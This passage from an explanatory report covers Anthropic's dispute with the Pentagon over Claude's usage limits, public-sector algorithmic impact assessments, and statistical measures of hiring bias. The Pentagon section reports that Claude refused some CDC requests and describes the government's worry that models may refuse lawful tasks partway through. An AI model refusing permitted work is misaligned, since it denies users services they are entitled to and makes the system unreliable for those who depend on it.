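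Anthropic also dropped an unconditional promise in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 had committed the company to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its safeguards. The company replaced this with weaker commitments, arguing in part that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors continued. Each of these changes may have been defensible, but a company can change its limits simply by publishing a new version of its own document, whereas the EU needs new legislation to remove a ban from the AI Act.

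### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The same month, Anthropic refused to drop two other limits, its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had already relaxed its usual policy for the Pentagon, for example by permitting foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. With the two bans still in place, the Pentagon granted the company a top-secret security clearance and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

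In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic did not agree by then, he would either designate the company a "supply chain risk", which implied that Claude endangered national security, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits, which implied that Claude was essential to national security.

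Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March the Pentagon issued formal designations under two laws:

- Section 3252, which dates from 2010, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system.
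- The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to disrupt or deny its use.

Because each law has its own route to court, Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in San Francisco and one in Washington.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond first, and misused section 3252. The Pentagon's reasons consisted of a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, which cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, two days after the memo's date, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about their draft contract, "I think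 we are very close here." Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The Washington appeals court had been less sympathetic from the start. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that when the court refused in April to suspend the second designation, it contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the prospect of judges managing military technology during a conflict. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk under the 2018 law. He also rejected the free speech claim because the majority believed the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

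Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the majority held that a supplier's good intentions were irrelevant under the 2018 law, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", listed beside "sabotage", meant something deceptive and subversive, which did not describe a contractor openly enforcing its terms. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

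On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

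### Who should decide on lawful military use?

The government has a better argument than its insults in February suggested. Voters choose the president who commands the armed forces and the Congress that makes the laws governing them, and can remove both, but they cannot remove the directors of an AI company. If every supplier of software, engines and satellites could add its own list of forbidden missions, private firms would be writing rules for the military. Commanders would have to ask them what the rules meant, and an officer facing an attack can't wait for an answer. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over operations. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected officials to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits.

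The Pentagon also fears that restrictions will make software fail at a critical moment. Anthropic trains some limits into Claude, and the D.C. Circuit noted that these limits had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A model that misjudged a lawful mission could stop halfway through. Katsas wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", in a passage quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon can test one version of Claude, but it will need later ones, and Anthropic decides how to train them. The government should not have to wait for an operation to fail before acting on this risk. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the government's position, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise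 the government or decline its business, but objected to a supplier of critical software keeping control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic answers the democratic objection by arguing that the law may not reflect any democratic choice about AI. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI enables new kinds of surveillance which "existing law was not written to address". Where Congress has not considered a practice, a clause allowing all lawful uses leaves the decision largely to the executive, which also makes the first judgement about what is lawful. This is a fair point, but it is a better argument for Congress to legislate than for a company to fill the gap indefinitely.

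Refusing to sell something is also different from vetoing its use. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, and Hegseth himself said it had many to choose from. Anthropic maintained that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, one of the two prohibited uses. If that is right, removing the limit could also make an operation fail, for instance if the system attacked the wrong target.

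The fear of sudden refusals has some basis, but the evidence was weaker than the majority's summary suggests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California examined one incident in detail, in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version for national security customers, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Accepting the new "all lawful uses" clause would have settled who was entitled to decide how the model was used, but it would not have removed the risk of refusals. A model refuses because of its training, which a contract does not change. The government's own lawyers argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights.

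The government's argument is a persuasive reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed the government could do. It is a weaker reason to keep Anthropic out of other companies' defence work, and it hardly supports Hegseth's original ban on all business with military contractors. The appeals court's majority would disagree about the defence work, since it thought the secretary could choose "a clean break" over the delay and expense of examining how each major contractor used Claude.

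### Contracts as a means of enforcement

Anthropic could do little to enforce its two limits even before the dispute. Lin described the policy for the Pentagon as "a purely contractual limit". Once a model was running on the Pentagon's systems, the company could not see the users' requests, change the model or shut it down. It would have learned of a breach only from a contractor, a journalist or the Pentagon itself.

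An Anthropic executive reportedly asked about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but Michael still cited the episode in his memo as evidence of a hostile attitude. If a supplier cannot inspect how a customer uses its product, and suffers for asking, it has to rely on the customer's good faith.

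A company can usually respond to a broken contract by ending it or suing, but neither is much of a threat to a customer with the powers of a state. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they remained in force. Henderson warned that the company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking designation. Competition further weakens the limits companies set. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater" in an internal memo that then leaked. OpenAI's published conditions on force and surveillance may prove to be real constraints, but they too depend on what the contract says and on whether anyone can check that they are followed.

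The contract kept the limits in place for about two years, and when the Pentagon wanted to remove them, it had to demand this openly and defend its position in court. Anthropic could withhold its model from the two uses, but it could not stop the Pentagon from pursuing them with another company's model.

An employer is a much weaker customer. If Anthropic noticed an employer using its model to read applicants' emotions, it could cut the employer off without fearing retaliation. But the employer could then switch to a less demanding supplier and continue.

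## The case for requiring an impact assessment

Whether software that ranks CVs harms applicants depends a good deal on who uses it and how. An employer might use it to rank two thousand applications for recruiters who then read them all, or let it reject nineteen hundred that nobody reads. The software may have learned from the employer's past hires, and so from its past prejudices, or it may only check for a required qualification. Because a ban would stop all of these uses and a general permission would allow them all, supporters of impact assessments want the decision to depend on the particular system, its setting and its safeguards.

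Supporters argue that requiring an assessment before deployment helps catch problems while they are easier to fix. An employer that discovers during design that its hiring tool marks down applicants for career breaks can change the specification or buy a different tool. Once it has signed a contract and reassigned its recruiters, fixing the problem is expensive, so the employer has a reason not to look for it. The duty to assess often falls on the deployer, because a software firm cannot know whether its customer's recruiters will read the rejected applications.

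The argument assumes that someone can foresee the harm, that the people who fill in the assessment are candid even though they usually want the project to go ahead, and that a bad result can stop or change the project. Even an honest and perceptive assessment does not help job applicants if the employer can ignore it. Canada's scheme is useful for examining these assumptions because the government publishes the questionnaire, the scoring rules and the completed assessments.

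### How Canada's assessment works

Canada launched its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in March 2019, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The directive binds about 97 federal institutions but no private employers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that may affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. It applies even if an official makes the final decision. One of the guide's examples is an AI tool that filters CVs to choose candidates for interview. The directive also covers pilots if their results affect real people. The tax agency, national security systems and pure research fall outside the directive,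 and a department can ask a government review board for an exception.

Before launch, a department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the procedure:

1. At the start of the design phase, the project team answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the measures that reduce the risk.
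2. The tool adds up the points for risk into a raw impact score of at most 169. Questions about data and about the effects on people account for nearly two-thirds of the maximum.
3. It adds up the points for mitigation, of which there are at most 77. If the department earns at least 80% of them, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing.
4. The resulting percentage determines the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV above that.
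5. Just before launch, the team repeats the assessment for the system it has actually built, and the department publishes the result.
6. The department reviews the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

The level determines what else the department must do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its 2023 version, attached these duties to each level:

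| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Analysis of effects on different groups | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Notice to affected people | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
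| Explanation | General, published | Individual, for any refusal | Individual, for any refusal | Individual, for any refusal |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

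Some duties, such as testing for bias before launch, monitoring the results and telling people how to challenge a decision, applied at every level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed extending notice to Level I and requiring a senior official to approve even the lowest-risk systems. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials.

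No assessment score leads to a refusal. A department with a Level IV system has to persuade ministers, which is a real obstacle, but the 2023 directive did not require anyone's specific approval at the two lowest levels. A department that skipped the assessment would breach the directive and could face whatever measures the Treasury Board thought appropriate.

### Scoring a hiring system

Suppose the employer with two thousand applicants is a federal department that plans to use a commercial CV ranker to choose whom to interview. The scores below are invented, but the maximums come from the current impact assessment tool.

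| Risk area | Maximum | CV ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 10 |
| System | 17 | 10 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 2 |
| Impact | 52 | 29 |
| Data | 55 | 32 |
| Raw impact score | 169 | 92 |

The raw score of 92 is 54% of the maximum. If the department earns 60 of the 77 mitigation points, or 78%, it gets no deduction and the ranker is at Level III. Two more points would take it past the 80% mark, and the tool would then reduce the score to about 78, or 46% of the maximum, which would put the ranker at Level II. Under the 2023 duties, the department would no longer need to have a human make the final decision or get its deputy head's approval for the system.

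A department might earn two points for something as minor as logging the occasions when staff overrode the ranker. A department just short of the mark therefore has a strong incentive to find two more points, whether or not they make applicants safer. However, the deduction can change the level only for systems that start slightly above a boundary. A system that scores 90% on risk stays at Level IV regardless of its safeguards, which seems right, since documentation and good intentions shouldn't make a very dangerous system look moderate.

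The instruction for unknown answers is harder to defend. A team that doesn't know an answer must choose the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious when the question is about safeguards, but not when it is about risk, because ignorance then lowers the score. Some newer questions handle this better by offering "unsure" as an answer and asking for an explanation.

### The government's assessment of its own hiring pilot

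The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which maintains the tool, has also used it to assess a hiring system. The Secretariat's human resources division planned to test Knockri, a commercial system that conducts and scores audio interviews, on about 350 candidates for administrative and executive posts. Knockri transcribes each answer and looks for descriptions of behaviour that the job requires. A candidate who mentions six of the ten behaviours listed for a question scores 60% on that question.

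The division's answers appear in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which used an earlier version of the questionnaire. The answers produced a raw score of 33 and a mitigation score of 37. The deduction lowered the raw score to a final score of 28, which put the system at Level I.

Some of the answers are hard to accept. The division rated the effect on candidates' economic interests as "little to no impact", partly because it assumed that many of them already had jobs. It answered that scoring an interview required no judgement or discretion. It also answered that the system would not use personal information as input, but the input was recordings of candidates' voices, which the same document later calls personal information. Its evidence that the software worked equally well for different demographic groups came from Knockri. It consulted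 outside academics and international organisations, but not candidates or their representatives.

At Level I, the directive required no expert review, no notice and no human involvement. The division still promised that a human resources adviser would review every candidate whatever the score, and that candidates could choose an in-person interview instead or challenge the result. Canadian hiring managers must also identify biases and barriers before they use any assessment method, according to the Government of Canada's *Artificial intelligence in the hiring process*. The pilot was therefore probably safer than a typical Level I system. But the main safeguards came from the division's own choices, and a less careful employer could have given the same answers about risk and offered candidates much less.

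The current questionnaire would make some of these answers harder to give. The old version asked what effects a decision would "likely" have. The new version, set out in Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), asks what effects it "could" have and how the department reached its rating. It also asks how serious it would be if the system wrongly overlooked someone. The department must say whether it has consulted the people most affected and, if not, explain why. These questions are better, but the department is still assessing its own project.

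### Three other schemes

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires only some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Public bodies and private firms that provide public services must do one for most high-risk uses. So must anyone who uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city council would need one to use CV-ranking software, but an ordinary private employer using the same software would not, even though the Act treats both uses as high-risk. The EU has postponed this duty to December 2027, along with other rules for high-risk AI.

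The council would have to describe how it will use the ranker, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, and what specific harms they may suffer. It would also have to describe its human oversight and what it will do if those harms occur, including how it will handle complaints. It may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case or on one by the provider. This saves work but could mean that nobody examines how the council's own recruiters use the scores. The council then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, but does not have to wait for approval.

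The US Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, set the rules for agencies' own use of AI in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. The memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. AI used to screen applicants for federal jobs is presumed to be high-impact, but an agency can decide that a particular system is not, for example because recruiters treat its score as a minor factor.

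An agency must test a high-impact system before deployment and write an assessment of its purpose, expected benefits, data, costs and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and an official must formally accept the remaining risk. If the system does not meet the minimum requirements, the agency must stop using it. This is the clearest power to block a system in any of the schemes, but the agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget, and the agency must publish a summary. An urgent need for a system may sometimes justify a waiver, but the officer who grants it works for the agency that wants the system.

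HUDERIA is a method for assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted it in November 2024. The assessor first analyses the context and the main risks, and considers whether AI is a suitable solution. The assessor then consults the people who may be affected. Each possible harm is rated by its scale, the number of people affected, and how reversible and how likely it is, and the assessor then draws up a plan to reduce it. HUDERIA's questions are the broadest of the four schemes, but nobody has to use it. A government can use it or another method to meet its duties under the Council's treaty on AI.

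| | Who assesses | What is covered | Who sees the result | Can it block use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | The federal department, with expert review from Level II | Systems that make or support administrative decisions | The public | No score forbids use; the highest levels need senior approval |
| EU, Article 27 | The deployer | Most high-risk uses by public services; credit scoring; life and health insurance | The market surveillance authority; for public authorities, generally also a summary in a public database | Not by itself; the authority can intervene under its other powers |
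| US, M-25-21 | The federal agency, with an internal reviewer | High-impact AI, except in national security systems | The agency; the public sees a list of uses and summaries of waivers | Yes, unless the agency grants a waiver |
| HUDERIA | Whoever adopts the method | Effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Depends on who adopts it | Only if a law or the adopter says so |

None of these schemes would by itself require an ordinary private employer to assess software that ranks CVs. A legislature could impose that requirement, but for now the strongest duties protect people applying for government jobs.

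### Effects that a bias figure misses

Unlike a bias audit, an impact assessment can deal with harms that fall equally on men and women, or on people who are not in the data.

People may change their behaviour because they expect software to judge them. An applicant might remove a trade union role from her CV or stop posting about politics under her own name. Someone with a speech impairment might not apply for a job that begins with an automated interview. An audit of the applications would not detect this last effect, because it covers only people who applied. To detect it, the employer would have to ask people who decided not to apply, or organisations that represent them, which is a good reason to include consultation in an assessment.

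The software may also eliminate recruiters' jobs or reduce their work to approving a list. Canada's questionnaire asks whether a project will have major effects on the number or roles of staff. The human resources division answered no for its pilot, which was reasonable for 350 candidates. The answer might differ if every department adopted such a system, since the division estimated that interviewing 400 candidates in person would take more than 400 hours.

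A third effect appears only when many employers buy from one vendor. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject one in five suitable applicants. If their errors are independent, a suitable applicant who applies to all five has about one chance in three thousand of being rejected by all of them. If all five use the same ranker with the same settings, and it makes the same mistake about her each time, the chance is one in five. The error rate at each employer is the same in both cases, and so is any comparison between men and women. But in the second case, some suitable applicants cannot get an interview with any employer that uses the ranker, however many they apply to.

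Real employers use different settings and criteria, so the true figure would lie between these extremes. A single employer would still find it hard to detect the problem, because it sees only its own applicants. Canada's questionnaire covers who developed a system, but not how many other departments use it. A regulator or researcher could compare the assessments to look for shared suppliers. The Canadian government's early version of a public AI register, which draws partly on published assessments, may make this easier for federal systems. Private employers rarely publish anything comparable.

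### Paperwork, or permission for bad systems?

Critics say that an organisation assessing its own project will learn to produce the right documents without changing what it does. The project team usually has a budget and a deadline, and a higher score means more work. The team can keep the score down without lying, because most questions leave room for judgement and it can resolve each doubt in its own favour. The hiring pilot is an uncomfortable example, since the organisation responsible for the tool presumably understood it better than anyone.

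The other complaint is that an assessment can make an unacceptable system look respectable. A department can announce that its system has passed a government assessment, although Canada's tool only sorts systems by risk and has no failing grade. The questionnaire asks about alternatives to automation and the consequences of not deploying the system, but no answer prevents a launch. If a department wanted to read emotions from applicants' faces, it could answer honestly, accept the resulting duties and proceed, unless another law stopped it.

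Supporters reply that publication gives officials a reason to answer carefully if they expect a trade union, a journalist or a rejected candidate to read the form. The directive required the government to publish the answers about the hiring pilot, so anyone can criticise them. Andrew Selbst, one of the scholars who first proposed these assessments, argued in 2021 that they can be useful even when companies comply half-heartedly, because policymakers learn from the documents how organisations build and test their systems. This benefits future applicants more than present ones. But publication works only if somebody reads the form, and candidates are unlikely to look for it if nobody has to tell them about the system.

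Outside review deals with the problem more directly. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers first check the department's answers against the evidence to confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies, they should pause until the department has addressed them. They then examine the data, the model, and its fairness, privacy and security, which may take one to three months. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before launch. A reviewer with access to the hiring pilot's documents would probably have questioned the answer about personal information during the initial check.

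But the reviewers are not fully independent. The department selects them and may pay them, which the guide lists as a possible conflict of interest. Their report goes to the senior official responsible for the programme, who must consider it but can launch the system anyway. The department is encouraged but not required to publish its response.

A more basic weakness is that review starts only at Level II, and the department's own answers determine the level. A team that underestimates the risk can therefore avoid the reviewers who would have corrected it. The government could cheaply reduce this problem by giving outsiders the power to check a random sample of Level I assessments and raise their level. Even a small chance of being checked would give every team a reason to answer candidly.

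This would still leave the department free to launch a system after a damning review. The American environmental statements on which Selbst and others modelled their proposals also do not oblige an agency to choose the least harmful project. But opponents can ask a court to halt a project if the statement is inadequate, so agencies have a strong reason to prepare it properly. The AI schemes give applicants no comparable right. Under the EU's Act, anyone may complain to the market surveillance authority about a breach, but the authority decides how to respond, and the council can keep using its ranker in the meantime.

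## How bias is measured

In Canada's hiring pilot, the company that sold the software supplied the evidence that it worked equally well for different groups. To check such a claim, an auditor has to start by counting how many people in each group applied and how many were selected. Suppose the employer has 2,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 are men, 500 are women and 500 did not state their sex. The screening system passes 300 of the men and 110 of the women on to the recruiters.

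### The impact ratio

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable result, here 30% for men and 22% for women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For women it is 22 ÷ 30, or about 0.73.

In the United States, the usual benchmark is 0.80. It comes from the four-fifths guideline, part of the guidelines on hiring tests that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. One of these agencies was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces workplace discrimination law. Under EEOC regulations (2024), officials generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of "adverse impact". The employer would have met the benchmark if ten more women had passed, bringing the number of women who passed to 120 and their pass rate to 24%.

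This evidence does not settle whether the employer discriminated. Under the guidelines, an employer may keep a test with an adverse impact if a study shows that the test predicts job performance or measures something important to the job. If two tests are about equally good, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how such requirements might apply to AI tools. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel has since declared the guidelines unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), and National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC plans to withdraw them. An auditor can calculate the ratio whether or not the guidelines remain in force.

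The same gap in pass rates lowers the ratio more when few people pass. If a tool passes 3% of men and 2% of women, the ratio is 0.67, although the rates differ by only one percentage point. A tool that passes 95% of men and 80% of women has a ratio of 0.84 and meets the benchmark, yet it rejects women at four times the rate of men.

The result also depends on which stage of hiring the auditor measures. Under the federal guidelines, officials look first at the whole hiring process, and if the final hires show no adverse impact, they do not usually examine each step. An employer whose software rejects too many women could therefore meet the guideline if its recruiters favoured women at interview. That would even out the totals without helping the women whom the software rejected.

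### Could the difference be chance?

Even a fair system would rarely pass exactly the same share of men and women. The two-proportion test compares the difference between the rates with the difference that chance alone would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. The employer's system passed 410 of 1,500 people, so p is 0.273. The denominator is about 0.024, so the difference of 0.08 gives a z of about 3.3. If the system treated men and women alike, a difference this large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in a thousand. By convention, statisticians call a result significant if z is above 1.96, which would happen by chance less than one time in twenty.

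Now suppose a smaller employer has 50 male and 50 female applicants, and its system passes 15 of the men and 11 of the women. The rates are again 30% and 22%, and the impact ratio is 0.73. But z is only about 0.9, and chance alone would produce a difference this large more than a third of the time. The employer fails to meet the four-fifths guideline, but there is no convincing evidence that its system treats women differently. The system could still be unfair, because the data are compatible with anything from a disadvantage of 25 percentage points for women to an advantage of nine.

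The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. If a system passes 30% of 10,000 men and 27% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.90, which comfortably passes, but z is about 4.7. The difference is almost certainly real, and 300 fewer women get an interview than if they had passed at the men's rate.

The guidelines allow for both problems. A smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is significant in "both statistical and practical terms", and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers. An auditor should therefore report the ratio, the significance test and the number of people in each group, though these figures don't show why the rates differ.

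### Errors and the limits of equality

Selection rates also do not show whether the right people passed. An employer could choose applicants by lottery and get an impact ratio close to 1. To measure mistakes, the auditor needs to know who was qualified, meaning who would have done the job well. There are then three common measures:

- The **false positive rate** is the share of unqualified applicants who pass.
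- The **false negative rate** is the share of qualified applicants whom the system rejects.
- The **predictive value** is the share of those who pass who are qualified.

A qualified applicant wants a low false negative rate, and a recruiter wants a high predictive value. The three measures usually cannot all be equal across groups if the groups differ in the share who are qualified.

An example with N applicants, of whom a share p is qualified, shows why. FNR is the false negative rate, FPR is the false positive rate and PPV is the positive predictive value.

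1. There are pN qualified applicants, and (1 − FNR) × pN of them pass.
2. These people make up a share PPV of everyone who passes. For each of them, (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV unqualified people also pass.
3. The number of unqualified people who pass is therefore (1 − FNR) × pN × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV.
4. Dividing by the number of unqualified applicants, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

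*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this equation to show that the three measures conflict. If two groups have the same predictive value and false negative rate, only the first term differs between them, and it depends on the share of each group that is qualified. Suppose the predictive value is 0.8 and the false negative rate is 0.2 in both groups, but 50% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified.

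| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified and pass | 400 | 240 |
| Unqualified and pass | 100 | 60 |
| Predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500, or 20% | 60 of 700, or about 8.6% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% |

An unqualified applicant in group A is more than twice as likely to pass as one in group B. The impact ratio is 0.60, below the four-fifths threshold, even though qualified applicants in both groups have the same chance of passing, and applicants who pass are equally likely to be qualified in either group.

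The employer could raise group B's false positive rate to 20% by passing another 80 unqualified people, but that would lower the group's predictive value to 63%. To equalise the selection rates, it would have to pass 500 people from group B, of whom at most 300 could be qualified. The conflict disappears if the groups have equal shares of qualified people or if the system never passes anyone unqualified, but few employers can count on either condition.

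In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a pass or fail. The first of their three conditions is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that, for example, about 70% of applicants given a 70% chance of being qualified are qualified. The second is that qualified people receive the same average score in each group, and the third is that unqualified people do too. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal shares of qualified people, and meeting them approximately requires coming close to one of these cases. The proof applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the software with human recruiters would not avoid the problem.

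Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a system that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The system's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found evidence for both claims. The recorded rate of reoffending was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones, so a system whose high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

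The mathematics is certain, but the share of people who are qualified often isn't. In their example, Kleinberg and colleagues describe reoffending as future arrest, which also depends on where the police look. An employer might define "qualified" by its managers' past appraisals. If the managers underrated women, the data will undercount qualified women, and a system that reproduces the managers' prejudice will look accurate. The employer also never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. To estimate the false negative rate, it could ask experts to judge a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the scores, or interview some low scorers anyway.

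### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 avoids having to define "qualified" by requiring auditors to compare selection rates rather than error rates. An employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has audited it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The law covers tools whose output is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides other conclusions. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection sets out the calculation.

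If the tool selects people or sorts them into categories, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If the tool gives scores, the auditor finds the median score for the whole sample and calculates each group's "scoring rate", the share of the group that scored above the median. The auditor then divides each group's scoring rate by the highest group rate to get its impact ratio. The auditor makes separate comparisons by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, and reports how many people were left out because their group was unknown.

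The data must come from real use of the tool, unless there are too few real cases for a statistically significant audit, in which case the auditor may use test data. Several employers may pool their data, but an employer that already uses the tool can rely on a pooled audit only if it has contributed its own. Pooling gives the auditor more data on small groups, but it can hide a problem at one employer. If the tool works badly with one firm's job descriptions, the results from nineteen other firms may bring the ratio back above 0.80.

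The rule sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool, though it may still face a claim under discrimination law. The auditor does not have to test whether differences are statistically significant or whether the tool predicts performance at work. A tool that picked candidates at random would therefore score well, while a useful tool might look biased because more people in one group have the required qualification.

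The rule also leaves out age and disability, because it takes its categories from a federal workforce report on sex, race and ethnicity, which the EEOC (2026) has moved to abolish. The federal guidelines leave them out too. Age would be fairly easy to add if applicants gave their dates of birth, although somebody would have to choose the age bands. Disability is much harder to add because many people prefer not to disclose it, and an average over all disabled applicants would hide differences between disabilities. For example, an audio interview might reject nearly everyone with a speech impairment but treat wheelchair users well. A better test would examine specific barriers with people who have the relevant disabilities.

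### Small groups and missing answers

Bias against a group defined by both sex and race can be much worse than bias measured by sex or race alone. In one of the department's invented examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". The impact ratio is 0.82 for women and 0.65 for Asian applicants, but only 0.33 for Asian women. An auditor who looked only at sex would find nothing below the benchmark.

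But the example includes only twelve Asian women, three of whom scored above the median. One of the two groups with the highest scoring rate, 75%, consists of four Pacific Islander men. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, their rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for white men would have fallen from 0.47 to about 0.35 even though the tool treated them no differently. An auditor could get a steadier benchmark by comparing each group with all other applicants, but the city requires a different calculation.

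The rule lets an auditor omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the department's larger example, the tool selects seven of seventeen Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised the ratio to about 0.90. These women are well under 2% of the sample, so the auditor could omit their ratio but would still have to explain the omission and publish their number and selection rate. This seems a reasonable compromise, since anyone can then work out the ratio. But if a group is always small, one employer's data may never give a reliable ratio for it. The federal guidelines suggest looking at a longer period, or at results from similar use elsewhere.

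Making many comparisons also makes false alarms more likely. With fourteen combined groups, an auditor compares thirteen with the one with the highest rate. If these comparisons were independent and the tool were fair, there would still be nearly an even chance of at least one "significant" difference. If the result for one small group is alarming, the auditor should collect more data before deciding whether the tool is biased.

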